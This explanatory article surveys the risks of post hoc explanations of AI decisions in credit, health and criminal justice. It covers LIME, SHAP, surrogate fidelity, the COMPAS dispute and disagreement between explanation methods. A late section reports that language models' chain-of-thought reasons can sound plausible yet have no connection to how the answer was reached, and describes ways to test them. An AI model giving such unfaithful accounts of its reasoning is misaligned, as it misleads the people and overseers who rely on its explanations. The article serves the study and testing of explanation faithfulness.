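# Risks created by explanations of AI decisions in high-stakes use

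## How AI decisions are explained and where explanations can go wrong

Explainable AI is a field of research that develops methods for showing people why or how an AI system produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use these methods when a model helps them decide who gets a loan, what treatment a patient needs or whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The need for explanations predates the term. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component, and by the mid-1990s researchers were turning trained neural networks into readable decision trees, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026). Explanations can themselves cause harm. For example, a loan applicant who is given the wrong reason for a refusal may spend a year trying to fix something that did not cause it.

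A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can damage someone's health or deprive them of their liberty, livelihood or home. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, contrasts such decisions with the ones for which researchers first developed machine learning, like handwriting recognition and online advertising. A badly chosen advertisement does almost no harm, but when the stakes are high, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. A single organisation often makes both kinds of decision. A bank, for example, may use one model to choose which customers see an advertisement and another to decide which customers to refuse credit.

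The decision subject is the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a patient. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or inform the decision, and the deployed model is the version of the model now in use for that purpose. It is often only part of the system. Martens and colleagues point out that AI systems may combine several models and usually add business rules, blacklists and whitelists. An accurate explanation of the model can therefore miss the rule that determined the decision.

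### Simple models and added explanations

A developer can make a model explainable by building an inherently interpretable one, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree. Alternatively, the developer can keep a complicated model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, divides the field this way.

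Post hoc methods exist because many accurate models are black boxes, with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow or workings that a company keeps secret. Many of these methods work on any model. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that they address one opaque system by adding a second complicated one. The reader learns about the model only through that second system, and the two may not match.

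In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that post hoc explanation of black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* even doubts that any high-stakes decision needs a black box. The disagreement is about how much accuracy a simple model gives up. According to the Royal Society, the loss can be small on some structured problems, while complex techniques such as deep learning get more out of very large datasets. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) would let financial firms use better-performing models of limited explainability if there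 are adequate safeguards.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation identifies the inputs behind one output, and a global explanation describes the general patterns in a model's behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a customer asking about a credit decision wants a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Readers can easily mistake one kind for the other, but an input that decided one applicant's case may hardly matter in the next.

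### One loan refusal, explained several ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the following formula and approves anyone who reaches 9:

Score = 2 × monthly income in thousands + 3 × years in current job − 4 × missed payments

An applicant earns 3,000 a month, has held the job for one year and has missed one payment. The score is 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, and the bank refuses the loan. This model is inherently interpretable, so anyone can check an explanation against it by hand, which isn't possible with a real black box.

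A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, whose numbers measure how the model's expected output changes once the value of an input is known. Attributions need a baseline for comparison, such as the average applicant. Say this applicant earns 4,000, has three years in the job and no missed payments, and scores 17. The refused applicant scores 12 points less, and the attributions split this gap into −2 for income, −6 for years in the job and −4 for the missed payment. In a formula this simple, each number is the weight times the gap from the average, so income, in thousands, gives 2 × (3 − 4) = −2.

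A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The applicant would have been approved with an income of 5,000 (10 + 3 − 4 = 9), a clean payment record (6 + 3 − 0 = 9), or another sixteen months in the job. Time in the job clearly has the largest attribution, yet changing either of the other inputs alone would also have reversed the refusal. These results are consistent because the attributions measure distance from the average applicant's score of 17, while the counterfactuals measure distance from the approval threshold of 9.

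A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to another model's outputs and presented as an explanation of that model. An auditor who could not see the bank's formula might collect past decisions and find that the rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment" reproduces most of them. If the rule agrees with the bank on 90 applicants in 100, its fidelity is 90%, but it is still wrong about how the bank decides. The rule would refuse someone with a missed payment, an income of 5,000 and three years in the job, but that person would score 15 under the bank's formula and get the loan.

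For images such as X-rays, a saliency map highlights the regions that most affected the model's output. The Royal Society cautions that such a map can show an expert which data were most relevant but gives limited insight into how the model used them.

Most people subject to these decisions will see none of this. They will get a written reason of a sentence or two, in a letter or on a screen. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a credit score, where a developer might want a dashboard for testing hypothetical cases, while a user may only need to know that a late payment lowered the score. A reason this short can leave out useful information. "You missed a payment" is true of the refused applicant, but it doesn't mention two other routes to approval.

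### From the model to the reader's next step

The model produces an output, a method computes an explanation of it, a screen or letter displays the explanation, and somebody reads it and acts. Researchers divide this sequence slightly differently. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) has phases for generating, communicating and comprehending an explanation, after which the recipient takes the new information into account when acting. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, separate the technical building blocks from the artefacts that users see and from the communication around them. They want researchers to test each part on its own as well as the whole, because testing one part may provide no information about another. For example, users can be pleased with an explanation that misdescribes the model.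 *X-SYS* (2026), a reference design for explanation systems, similarly puts the model, the explanation method and the user interface in separate services.

Explanations can go wrong when the model changes. Suppose the bank raises the weight on missed payments from 4 to 6, but its explanation software keeps using the old formula. The applicant still hears that an income of 5,000 would be enough. Under the new formula, that income gives 10 + 3 − 6 = 7, and the bank refuses the applicant again. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes the question of whether an explanation comes directly from the model that makes the decisions or from a surrogate. In this example, the bank's explanations come from neither the current model nor a surrogate of it.

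The explanation method can add errors of its own. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it. In another of their examples, two runs of an approximate SHAP calculation on the same model and data produce different sets of important inputs because the random seeds differ.

At the display stage, someone chooses what the reader will see. The bank has at least three counterfactuals to choose from for the refused applicant. If it shows only the one about income, and the missed payment is a clerical error, the applicant won't know to dispute it. A provider can also choose explanations that serve its own interests. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would together have brought approval, but doesn't tell her that being a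 man would also have brought it. Showing more carries different risks. Telling applicants what income they need reveals part of the bank's rule. Explanations that rely on past cases may expose details about the people in those cases, and a list of a hundred inputs can make the useful one hard to find.

Readers then draw conclusions from the explanation, some of which it does not support. Participants in the study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) were good at interpreting what an explanation stated but struggled to identify what it left unspecified. The refused applicant might take the −6 for time in the job as proof that people who change jobs default on loans, when the number reflects only how the bank's formula treats job tenure. Martens and colleagues observe that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble separating why a system refused credit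 from why a person is not creditworthy. Professional readers also risk overreliance, which means following an AI output when it is wrong. A convincing explanation attached to a bad recommendation may make a doctor or loan officer more willing to accept it.

The last step is how the reader acts on the explanation. An applicant who finds better-paid work and applies again has used the explanation for recourse, which means turning an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. An applicant who gets a relative to pay money into the account every month, so that income appears to be 5,000, has gamed the system, because this changes the input but not the applicant's ability to repay.

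Acting on an explanation in good faith can also cause harm. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case from a workshop of 33 developers, designers, legal experts and policymakers. A model rates a patient as high-risk, and the explanation attributes much of the risk to weight. The patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which often accompanies excess weight but is not included in the model. The model is now likely to underestimate this patient's risk. A few such patients would barely affect the model's overall accuracy, but it would drop if doctors made weight loss a standard response. Workshop participants also expected explanations to benefit some people more than others. If an automated system screened tenants, brokers and well-informed applicants would learn from each refusal how to adjust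 the next application, while people already at a disadvantage would keep being rejected.

### Published lists of the risks

In a 2019 briefing, the Royal Society listed deception and gaming among the risks of explanations, under the heading "Explainability can have downsides". For deception, it cited a study of the reasons a social media company gave users for the advertisements they saw. Those reasons were consistently misleading and omitted details that would have helped users understand, and perhaps influence, how advertisers targeted them. To illustrate gaming, the Royal Society explained that tax evaders can avoid the signs investigators look for in a tax return if those signs become widely known.

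Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. One page of the guidance, *Benefits and risks*, covers four risks that came up in the ICO's conversations with industry. All four reflect industry's worry about telling people too much, and none concerns an explanation that is wrong. The ICO regards the risks as manageable. It does not think the explanations it recommends will normally disclose trade secrets, and it tells organisations to start from openness, then justify and document whatever they withhold. The guidance is now under review because of changes in UK data law.

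Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a supervisor's perspective and list five limitations, which mostly concern the explanation methods. These include inaccuracy, instability (a small change in the input leads to a drastically different explanation), and failure to generalise (an explanation does not hold for a broader population). They also note the absence of a ground truth, meaning that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

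*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, a 2025 preprint by seventeen researchers who revised it for journal publication in 2026, has the longest list. It gives seven causes of bad explanations and seven resulting harms: wrong decisions, lower adoption of AI, privacy breaches, leaks of intellectual property, manipulation, unfair decisions and wasted effort. One harm can have several causes. For example, someone may decide wrongly because the explanation misdescribes the model, or because it is accurate but they cannot follow it. The paper's example of wasted effort is a card company that explains to customers, without being asked, why it did not flag their transactions. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, this would cost a million dollars a day.

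Sorted by the stage at which each risk arises, the four lists compare as follows.

| Stage | Royal Society | ICO | Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Martens and colleagues (causes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and explanation method | Plausible but inaccurate explanations | None | Inaccuracy, instability, failure to generalise, no ground truth | Unfaithful, unstable |
| Display | Deception, release of sensitive information | Commercial secrets, other people's personal data | None | Cherry-picked, revealing, irrelevant, unnecessary |
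| Reader | Misplaced trust | Distrust | Misleading but plausible interpretations | Incoherent |
| Action | Gaming | Gaming | None | None, though one example has fraudsters adapting |

Some placements are debatable. Deception, for instance, can begin with the choice of method. A bigger weakness is that the lists include no rates. Many of their examples are hypothetical, and Martens and colleagues put the frequency and severity of each cause and harm first among the topics that still need research.

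### Why people still want explanations

None of the four lists comes with advice to stop explaining. People who don't know why they were refused cannot tell whether the decision was based on a mistake, so they have little to go on in an appeal. According to a white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted on knowing why a lender refused credit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider supervisors unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand, and warn that bias in such a model is more likely to go undetected. The ICO weighs the risks of explaining against those of not explaining, which include regulatory action, damage to reputation and a disengaged public.

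So far, the people who build models have benefited more from explanations than the people whose cases the models decide. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that local explanations were used overwhelmingly by engineers and data scientists, mostly to audit models before deployment. According to Newman's summary for Brookings, organisations were slow to pass explanations on to users partly because of privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good enough information in real time.

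The Royal Society argues that important human decisions in health care, justice and public services come with second opinions, audits and rights of appeal, which developed over time because people often cannot explain their own decisions. It makes this point in response to the objection that it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person. An AI system that takes over such a decision does not automatically have those safeguards. For this reason, its briefing treats explanation as possibly only a first step towards accountability.

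How much people want an explanation also depends on what they could do with it. In 2018, citizens' juries in Britain weighed explanation against accuracy in four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching kidney donors with recipients and selecting offenders for rehabilitation programmes. The Royal Society reports that jurors put accuracy first in the medical cases and valued explanations highly in criminal justice. They cared more about explanations where people might need them to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour.

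## Explanations that do not match the model in use

An explanation can only help someone challenge a decision if it describes what produced that decision. Post hoc explanations often describe this only approximately, because their methods estimate a model's behaviour from a sample of its outputs. An explanation can also accurately describe the wrong thing, such as last year's model or a model whose output a business rule later overrode.

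### How LIME approximates a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one output by fitting a simple model to the deployed model's behaviour around that one case. It chooses the simple model with this formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case being explained, f is the deployed model, and g is any model in G, the set of simple models that could serve as explanations, usually short weighted sums. The weight πₓ is larger for cases closer to x, L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f under those weights, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs in g. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest total of L and Ω(g), and ξ(x) is that model.

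To calculate L, LIME creates artificial cases by randomly removing parts of x. It runs each one through the deployed model and adds up the weighted squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In this formula, z is an artificial case, and z′ is a simplified version of it that lists which parts are present. D is the distance between two cases, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood around x.

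The explanation can depend on the σ that the developer chooses. Suppose the bank in the loan example stops counting income above 5,000 a month, so that income adds 2 points per thousand up to a maximum of 10. The refused applicant earns 3,000 and is 4 points short. A line fitted to incomes between 2,000 and 4,000 has a slope of 2 points per thousand, which is right for this applicant. If σ is so large that incomes of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000 count equally, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 point per thousand. The applicant would conclude that they need to earn another 4,000 a month to be approved, when another 2,000 is enough.

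The artificial cases are a second source of error. LIME creates them by greying out patches of a photograph or deleting words from a text. A model trained on whole photographs may respond oddly to one with half its patches greyed out, and LIME will fit its explanation to those odd responses.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model's behaviour is highly irregular even close to x, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggested estimating how well each explanation fits and showing the estimate to the user.

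### How SHAP approximates a model

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the players who contributed to it. The attribution to input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |F| and |S| are the numbers of inputs in F and S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's expected output when only the values of the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when the value of i also becomes known. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every order in which the inputs could become known.

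With three inputs, as in the loan formula, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two sets containing one other input, and 1/3 when i comes last. The order makes no difference in that formula because it only adds a separate contribution from each input. Learning the refused applicant's income changes the expected score by −2 whatever else is known. In a model where inputs interact, the change depends on the order, and the attribution is an average over the orders.

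Lundberg and Lee proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, for a given choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features S, only SHAP values satisfy three properties they consider desirable. One is local accuracy, which requires the attributions and the baseline to add up to the model's output. The proof supports how SHAP divides the output among the features, but it takes v(S) as given, and in practice software has to estimate it.

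A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets of inputs, so general-purpose versions of SHAP work from a sample. A more serious problem is that most models can't run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the average output among cases that share the known values. As a shortcut, they suggested assuming that the inputs are independent and filling in the missing ones from the whole population. This can create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the current job if the bank's model also used age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists such unrealistic inputs among the common ways attributions fail.

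Without the shortcut, correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model's score is 2 × income in thousands. Half the applicants live in the north and earn 5,000, and the rest live in the south and earn 3,000, so the average score is 8. A southern applicant scores 6. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, learning either the applicant's income or region lowers the expected score to 6, so SHAP attributes −1 to each, although the model doesn't use region. With the shortcut, income gets −2 and region gets 0.

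The attribution of −1 to region correctly describes what region reveals about the score, but an applicant would wrongly read it as describing what the model used. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of v(S) agree only when all the inputs are independent, and income and address rarely are. Here a single method gives two different attributions, depending on a setting that the applicant never sees.

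### Why high fidelity can mislead

A developer can easily measure a surrogate's fidelity by running it and the model it explains on the same cases and counting how often they agree. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, refuses 1,000 of them, and explains its decisions with a surrogate whose fidelity is 98%. The two models disagree on 200 applicants. If the bank refused all 200, a fifth of its refusals come with an explanation from a model that would have approved the applicant.

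The overall figure hides this because most applicants were approved, and approvals need little explanation. A "surrogate" that approves everyone would have 90% fidelity at this bank but could not explain a single refusal. Fidelity is more informative when reported separately for refusals, where the 98% surrogate has a fidelity of only 80%.

Even if the two models agreed on every case, they might use different inputs. In the example of the northern and southern applicants, the rule "6 points for the south, 10 for the north" reproduces every score without using income. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but do not use race explicitly. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the available data, a surrogate might imitate such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. A judge or defendant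 who took this rule for an explanation would wrongly believe that the model uses race explicitly.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin had in mind COMPAS, a commercial scoring system with a secret formula that US courts and jails use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, fitted to 6,172 people. The regression predicted whether a person had a medium or high score from their race, sex, age bracket, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether they reoffended within two years.

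With the other inputs held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The regression's published coefficients imply that a white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge and no earlier or later offences had about an 18% chance of a medium or high score, compared with about 26% for a black man of the same age group and record.

Rudin accuses ProPublica of concluding from an approximation that COMPAS uses race. ProPublica wrote that race was "quite predictive of a higher score", which is a weaker claim. ProPublica's regression could not have been a copy of the COMPAS formula, because one of its inputs, later reoffending, had not yet happened when the defendants were scored. The regression describes who gets high scores, which is worth knowing, but it can't establish how COMPAS arrives at them.

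Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the estimate for race is unreliable because ProPublica assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score. ProPublica's regression treats everyone from 25 to 45 alike. To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and traced the lowest score at each age, assuming that it belonged to people with no other risk factors. The resulting curve falls steeply among the young and then flattens. Under the formula in the paper's 2018 preprint, a 26-year-old gets about 0.74 more raw points than a 44-year-old for age alone. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white defendants. If that is also true within the 25-to-45 bracket, some of the effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

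Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tested whether race helped to predict what was left. For the general reoffending score, adding race reduced the prediction error of four types of model by 1.5% to 2.7%. They consider this a small difference and conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not prove that race is absent from the formula, because a model that predicts the scores well need not use the same inputs. They make the same argument against ProPublica, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

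*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica's report on COMPAS, also concludes that the report failed to show racial bias. But ProPublica had a second finding that does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues respond that a simple model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure. That is an argument about what fairness means, and the error rates differ whatever the formula contains.

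The vendor's own description of COMPAS was also unreliable. Its guide for practitioners prints an equation that multiplies age by a weight. This would make the relationship between age and the score a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found a curve. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the guide's description was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the description was an equation and that practitioners or reporters could easily take it literally.

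Even the number of inputs was in dispute. Rudin had argued that with more than 130 questionnaire items and a 1% rate of typing errors, over half of all questionnaires would contain a mistake. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items do not feed into the risk score. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues put the number of inputs to the violence score at 26 or fewer. At the same error rate, about 23% of violence scores would then have a mistake in their inputs. That would still affect many people, but far fewer than outsiders had estimated without access to the formula.

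Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered incorrect data on his COMPAS form. He found the error afterwards, but because the scoring method is secret, he could not show that the error had affected his score, so he could not get the decision changed. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of four years of scores at a jail in New Mexico, shows that COMPAS has remained in use since the dispute.

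### When something other than the explained model decides

An explanation can match one model perfectly and still misdescribe a decision made by another. This can happen when an update to the model doesn't reach the explanation software. Financial firms often have procedures for managing such changes, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that it is unclear what counts as a change when the model is an AI system. They cite a Bank of England warning that some complex models update automatically as new data arrive. An explanation tool tested against such a model in January may no longer match it by March, even though nobody decided to replace the model.

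Attributions can also go out of date even when the model stays the same, because they depend on the comparison group. Suppose the average applicant's income rises from 4,000 to 5,000. Under the original loan formula, the attribution for an income of 3,000 changes from −2 to 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Software that still uses the old average will understate how far this applicant's income is below the current average. A deployer therefore needs to record the versions of both the comparison data and the model.

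Business rules outside the model cause a starker mismatch. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has applied in the past 90 days, whatever their score. An average applicant who applies twice in that period has a score of 17, well above the threshold of 9, and every attribution is zero. If the software has to print a main reason for the refusal, any reason it takes from the model will be false.

People also override or adjust model outputs. The COMPAS risk scores leave out the current charge, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences received the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to weigh the seriousness of the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. Those who do know still can't tell how many points the score gives for age or earlier offences, which makes it hard to judge how much a serious charge should add. If a judge adjusted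 the score for the charge, an explanation of the score would cover only part of the bail decision, and the judge would have to explain the rest.

Deployers may also be unable to inspect the model they use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood their AI technologies because these came from third parties. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that vendors may be reluctant to explain how their models work or were trained. Supervisors respond differently. US guidance lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output, and on comparison with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. The US approach lets banks use more models, but they have to study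 their own systems from the outside, much as ProPublica studied COMPAS.

### Rudin's argument and a reply

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes because a useful explanation is simpler than the original model and must therefore be wrong for some cases. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate model matches the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them. The deployer also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

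Rudin adds that an explanation can be correct and still too incomplete to be useful. In one of her examples, saliency maps for an image classifier highlight almost the same parts of a dog photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". She would prefer to call many post hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", terms that would also have suited ProPublica's regression.

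Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, accepted that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. In one example, they applied LIME to a text classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation did not need to be exact for this purpose, because it gave the developers a specific problem to look for and they could confirm it in the data.

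Incomplete explanations can also be exactly true. "You would have been approved with an income of 5,000" leaves out most of the model, yet the bank can check it by running the deployed model with only that input changed. The bank can partly check surrogates too. The reader Rudin describes can't tell which explanations are wrong, but the bank can run both models and withhold the surrogate's explanation wherever they disagree.

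This reply works best for developers, who can test an explanation before relying on it. It helps a loan applicant or a defendant less, because they get one explanation and can't run the model. Comparing outputs also doesn't show whether the surrogate uses the same inputs as the model, so the stronger part of Rudin's argument still holds. A deployer that keeps a black box anyway can at least state what its explanations are meant to show and test whether they do so for the deployed model.

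### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness change some inputs and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight such measures and shows with a small example that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

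Infidelity is the average squared gap between the changes in output that the attributions predict and the changes that occur. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the most important inputs remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those inputs are removed. A faithful explanation should have low infidelity, low sufficiency (despite the name) and high comprehensiveness.

The example model has four inputs, A to D, and an output of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Three explanations give different attributions, and the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-rated inputs.

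| Attributions to A, B, C, D | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure. The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input is the worst on the other two measures. This happens because the inputs interact. A matters most when everything else is present, but A and B on their own produce an output of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues built this artificial example to prove that such reversals are possible, so it isn't evidence of how common they are. It does show that a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three explanations as the most faithful by choosing which measure to use.

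Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is the correct one in general. Anyone testing an attribution has to assume either that it predicts what happens when an input changes or that it only identifies the important inputs. Which of these matters depends on what people will use the explanation for.

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in credit refusal letters. It uses a version of Shapley values to divide an applicant's risk score among the factors behind it, then names the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. If the heavy credit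 use was recorded by mistake, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Changing one factor then makes no difference, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking method to use, but they think the comparison group should be applicants close to the approval threshold, because the letter has to explain why this person fell short of it. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile for comparison, although their procedure allows either.

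All of these tests remove inputs, which creates artificial cases, a weakness they share with the methods they evaluate. When the output drops, the removed input may have been important, or the model may be reacting to something it never saw in training. The tests also assume that the model alone makes the decision. Shanklin and colleagues explicitly set human intervention aside, so the explanation in a refusal letter could pass every test even if a loan officer had refused the application for some other reason.

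### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write its own explanation, either after its answer or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering. These explanations are persuasive because they read like a person's account of a decision. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn that the reason given in a chain of thought can sound plausible but have no connection to how the model reached its answer. They argue that standard training does nothing to make the two match. This is a reason to test models' explanations, though it does not establish how often the stated reasons are wrong.

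The deletion tests also work on language models, with some changes. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's one year in the job was the deciding factor. The bank can change one year to ten, leave the rest of the application alone and run the model again. Language models choose each word partly at random and, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the bank would have to run both versions many times. If the model recommends refusal in 80 of 100 runs with one year in the job and in 78 of 100 with ten, job tenure was not the deciding factor.

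A large difference would be more reassuring, but it would show only that job tenure affected the recommendation. The model might, for example, have treated short tenure as a sign of youth while its explanation cited unstable income. To rule that out, the bank would also have to vary the applicant's age, and then any other trait the model might infer from tenure.

Madsen and colleagues try to train a model so that its explanations match how it works. Their model, Steerling-8B, passes its internal state through a layer of human-readable concepts, and the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from that layer. The model also trains on text with words masked out, so it learns to handle missing words. This addresses the problem of artificial inputs more directly than LIME or SHAP can, since those methods have to work with whatever model they are given. However, part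 of the sum comes from a component with no human-readable labels, and knowing the exact size of its contribution doesn't explain what it means.

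## Different explanations of the same decision

A bank could discard every unfaithful explanation and still have several that give different reasons for the same refusal. In the loan example, the bank refused an applicant with an income of 3,000, one year in the job and one missed payment. Three correct explanations of the model's decision on this applicant give different reasons. The largest SHAP attribution is for the short time in the job, one counterfactual points to income, and another points to the missed payment.

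Researchers call this the disagreement problem. It matters because applicants usually get one explanation and act on it. Depending on which explanation the bank sends, this applicant might stay in the job longer, look for better pay or check whether the missed payment is a mistake.

### Where the differences come from

The choice of method alone can change the main reason given for a decision. Gradient methods, which are common for neural networks, measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. In the loan formula, the gradients are the weights. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that input.

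| Method | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | −4 | Missed payments |
| Gradient × Input | 6 | 3 | −4 | Income |
| SHAP | −2 | −6 | −4 | Years in job |

Each method ranks a different input first, and their results differ on whether job tenure helped the applicant. Gradient × Input gives tenure +3 because the applicant's one year in the job adds 3 points to the score. SHAP gives it −6 because the average applicant gets 9 points for tenure, 6 more than this applicant. Both numbers are right, but checking them requires the formula, which the reader of a black box's explanations doesn't have.

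Counterfactual methods vary just as much. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, compares how different counterfactual methods explained one refusal in an Australian credit dataset with 14 inputs. One method changed only whether the person had a bank account, and another changed only their other investments. A third changed all 14 inputs, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. A single method can also produce many answers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs.

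Attributions also depend on the reference point. The bank could also defend comparing the refused applicant only with people who recently changed jobs. Suppose these people on average earn 4,000, have one year in the job and have no missed payments. An applicant with these values scores 11. The attribution to job tenure then goes from −6 to 0, and the missed payment has the largest attribution, at −4.

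Random sampling can change the explanation even when the applicant's data stays the same, because two inputs with similar attributions can swap ranks when the software draws a new sample. A larger sample reduces the problem. Fixing the random seed only hides it, because the bank then gets the same explanation every time, but a different seed could have produced another one.

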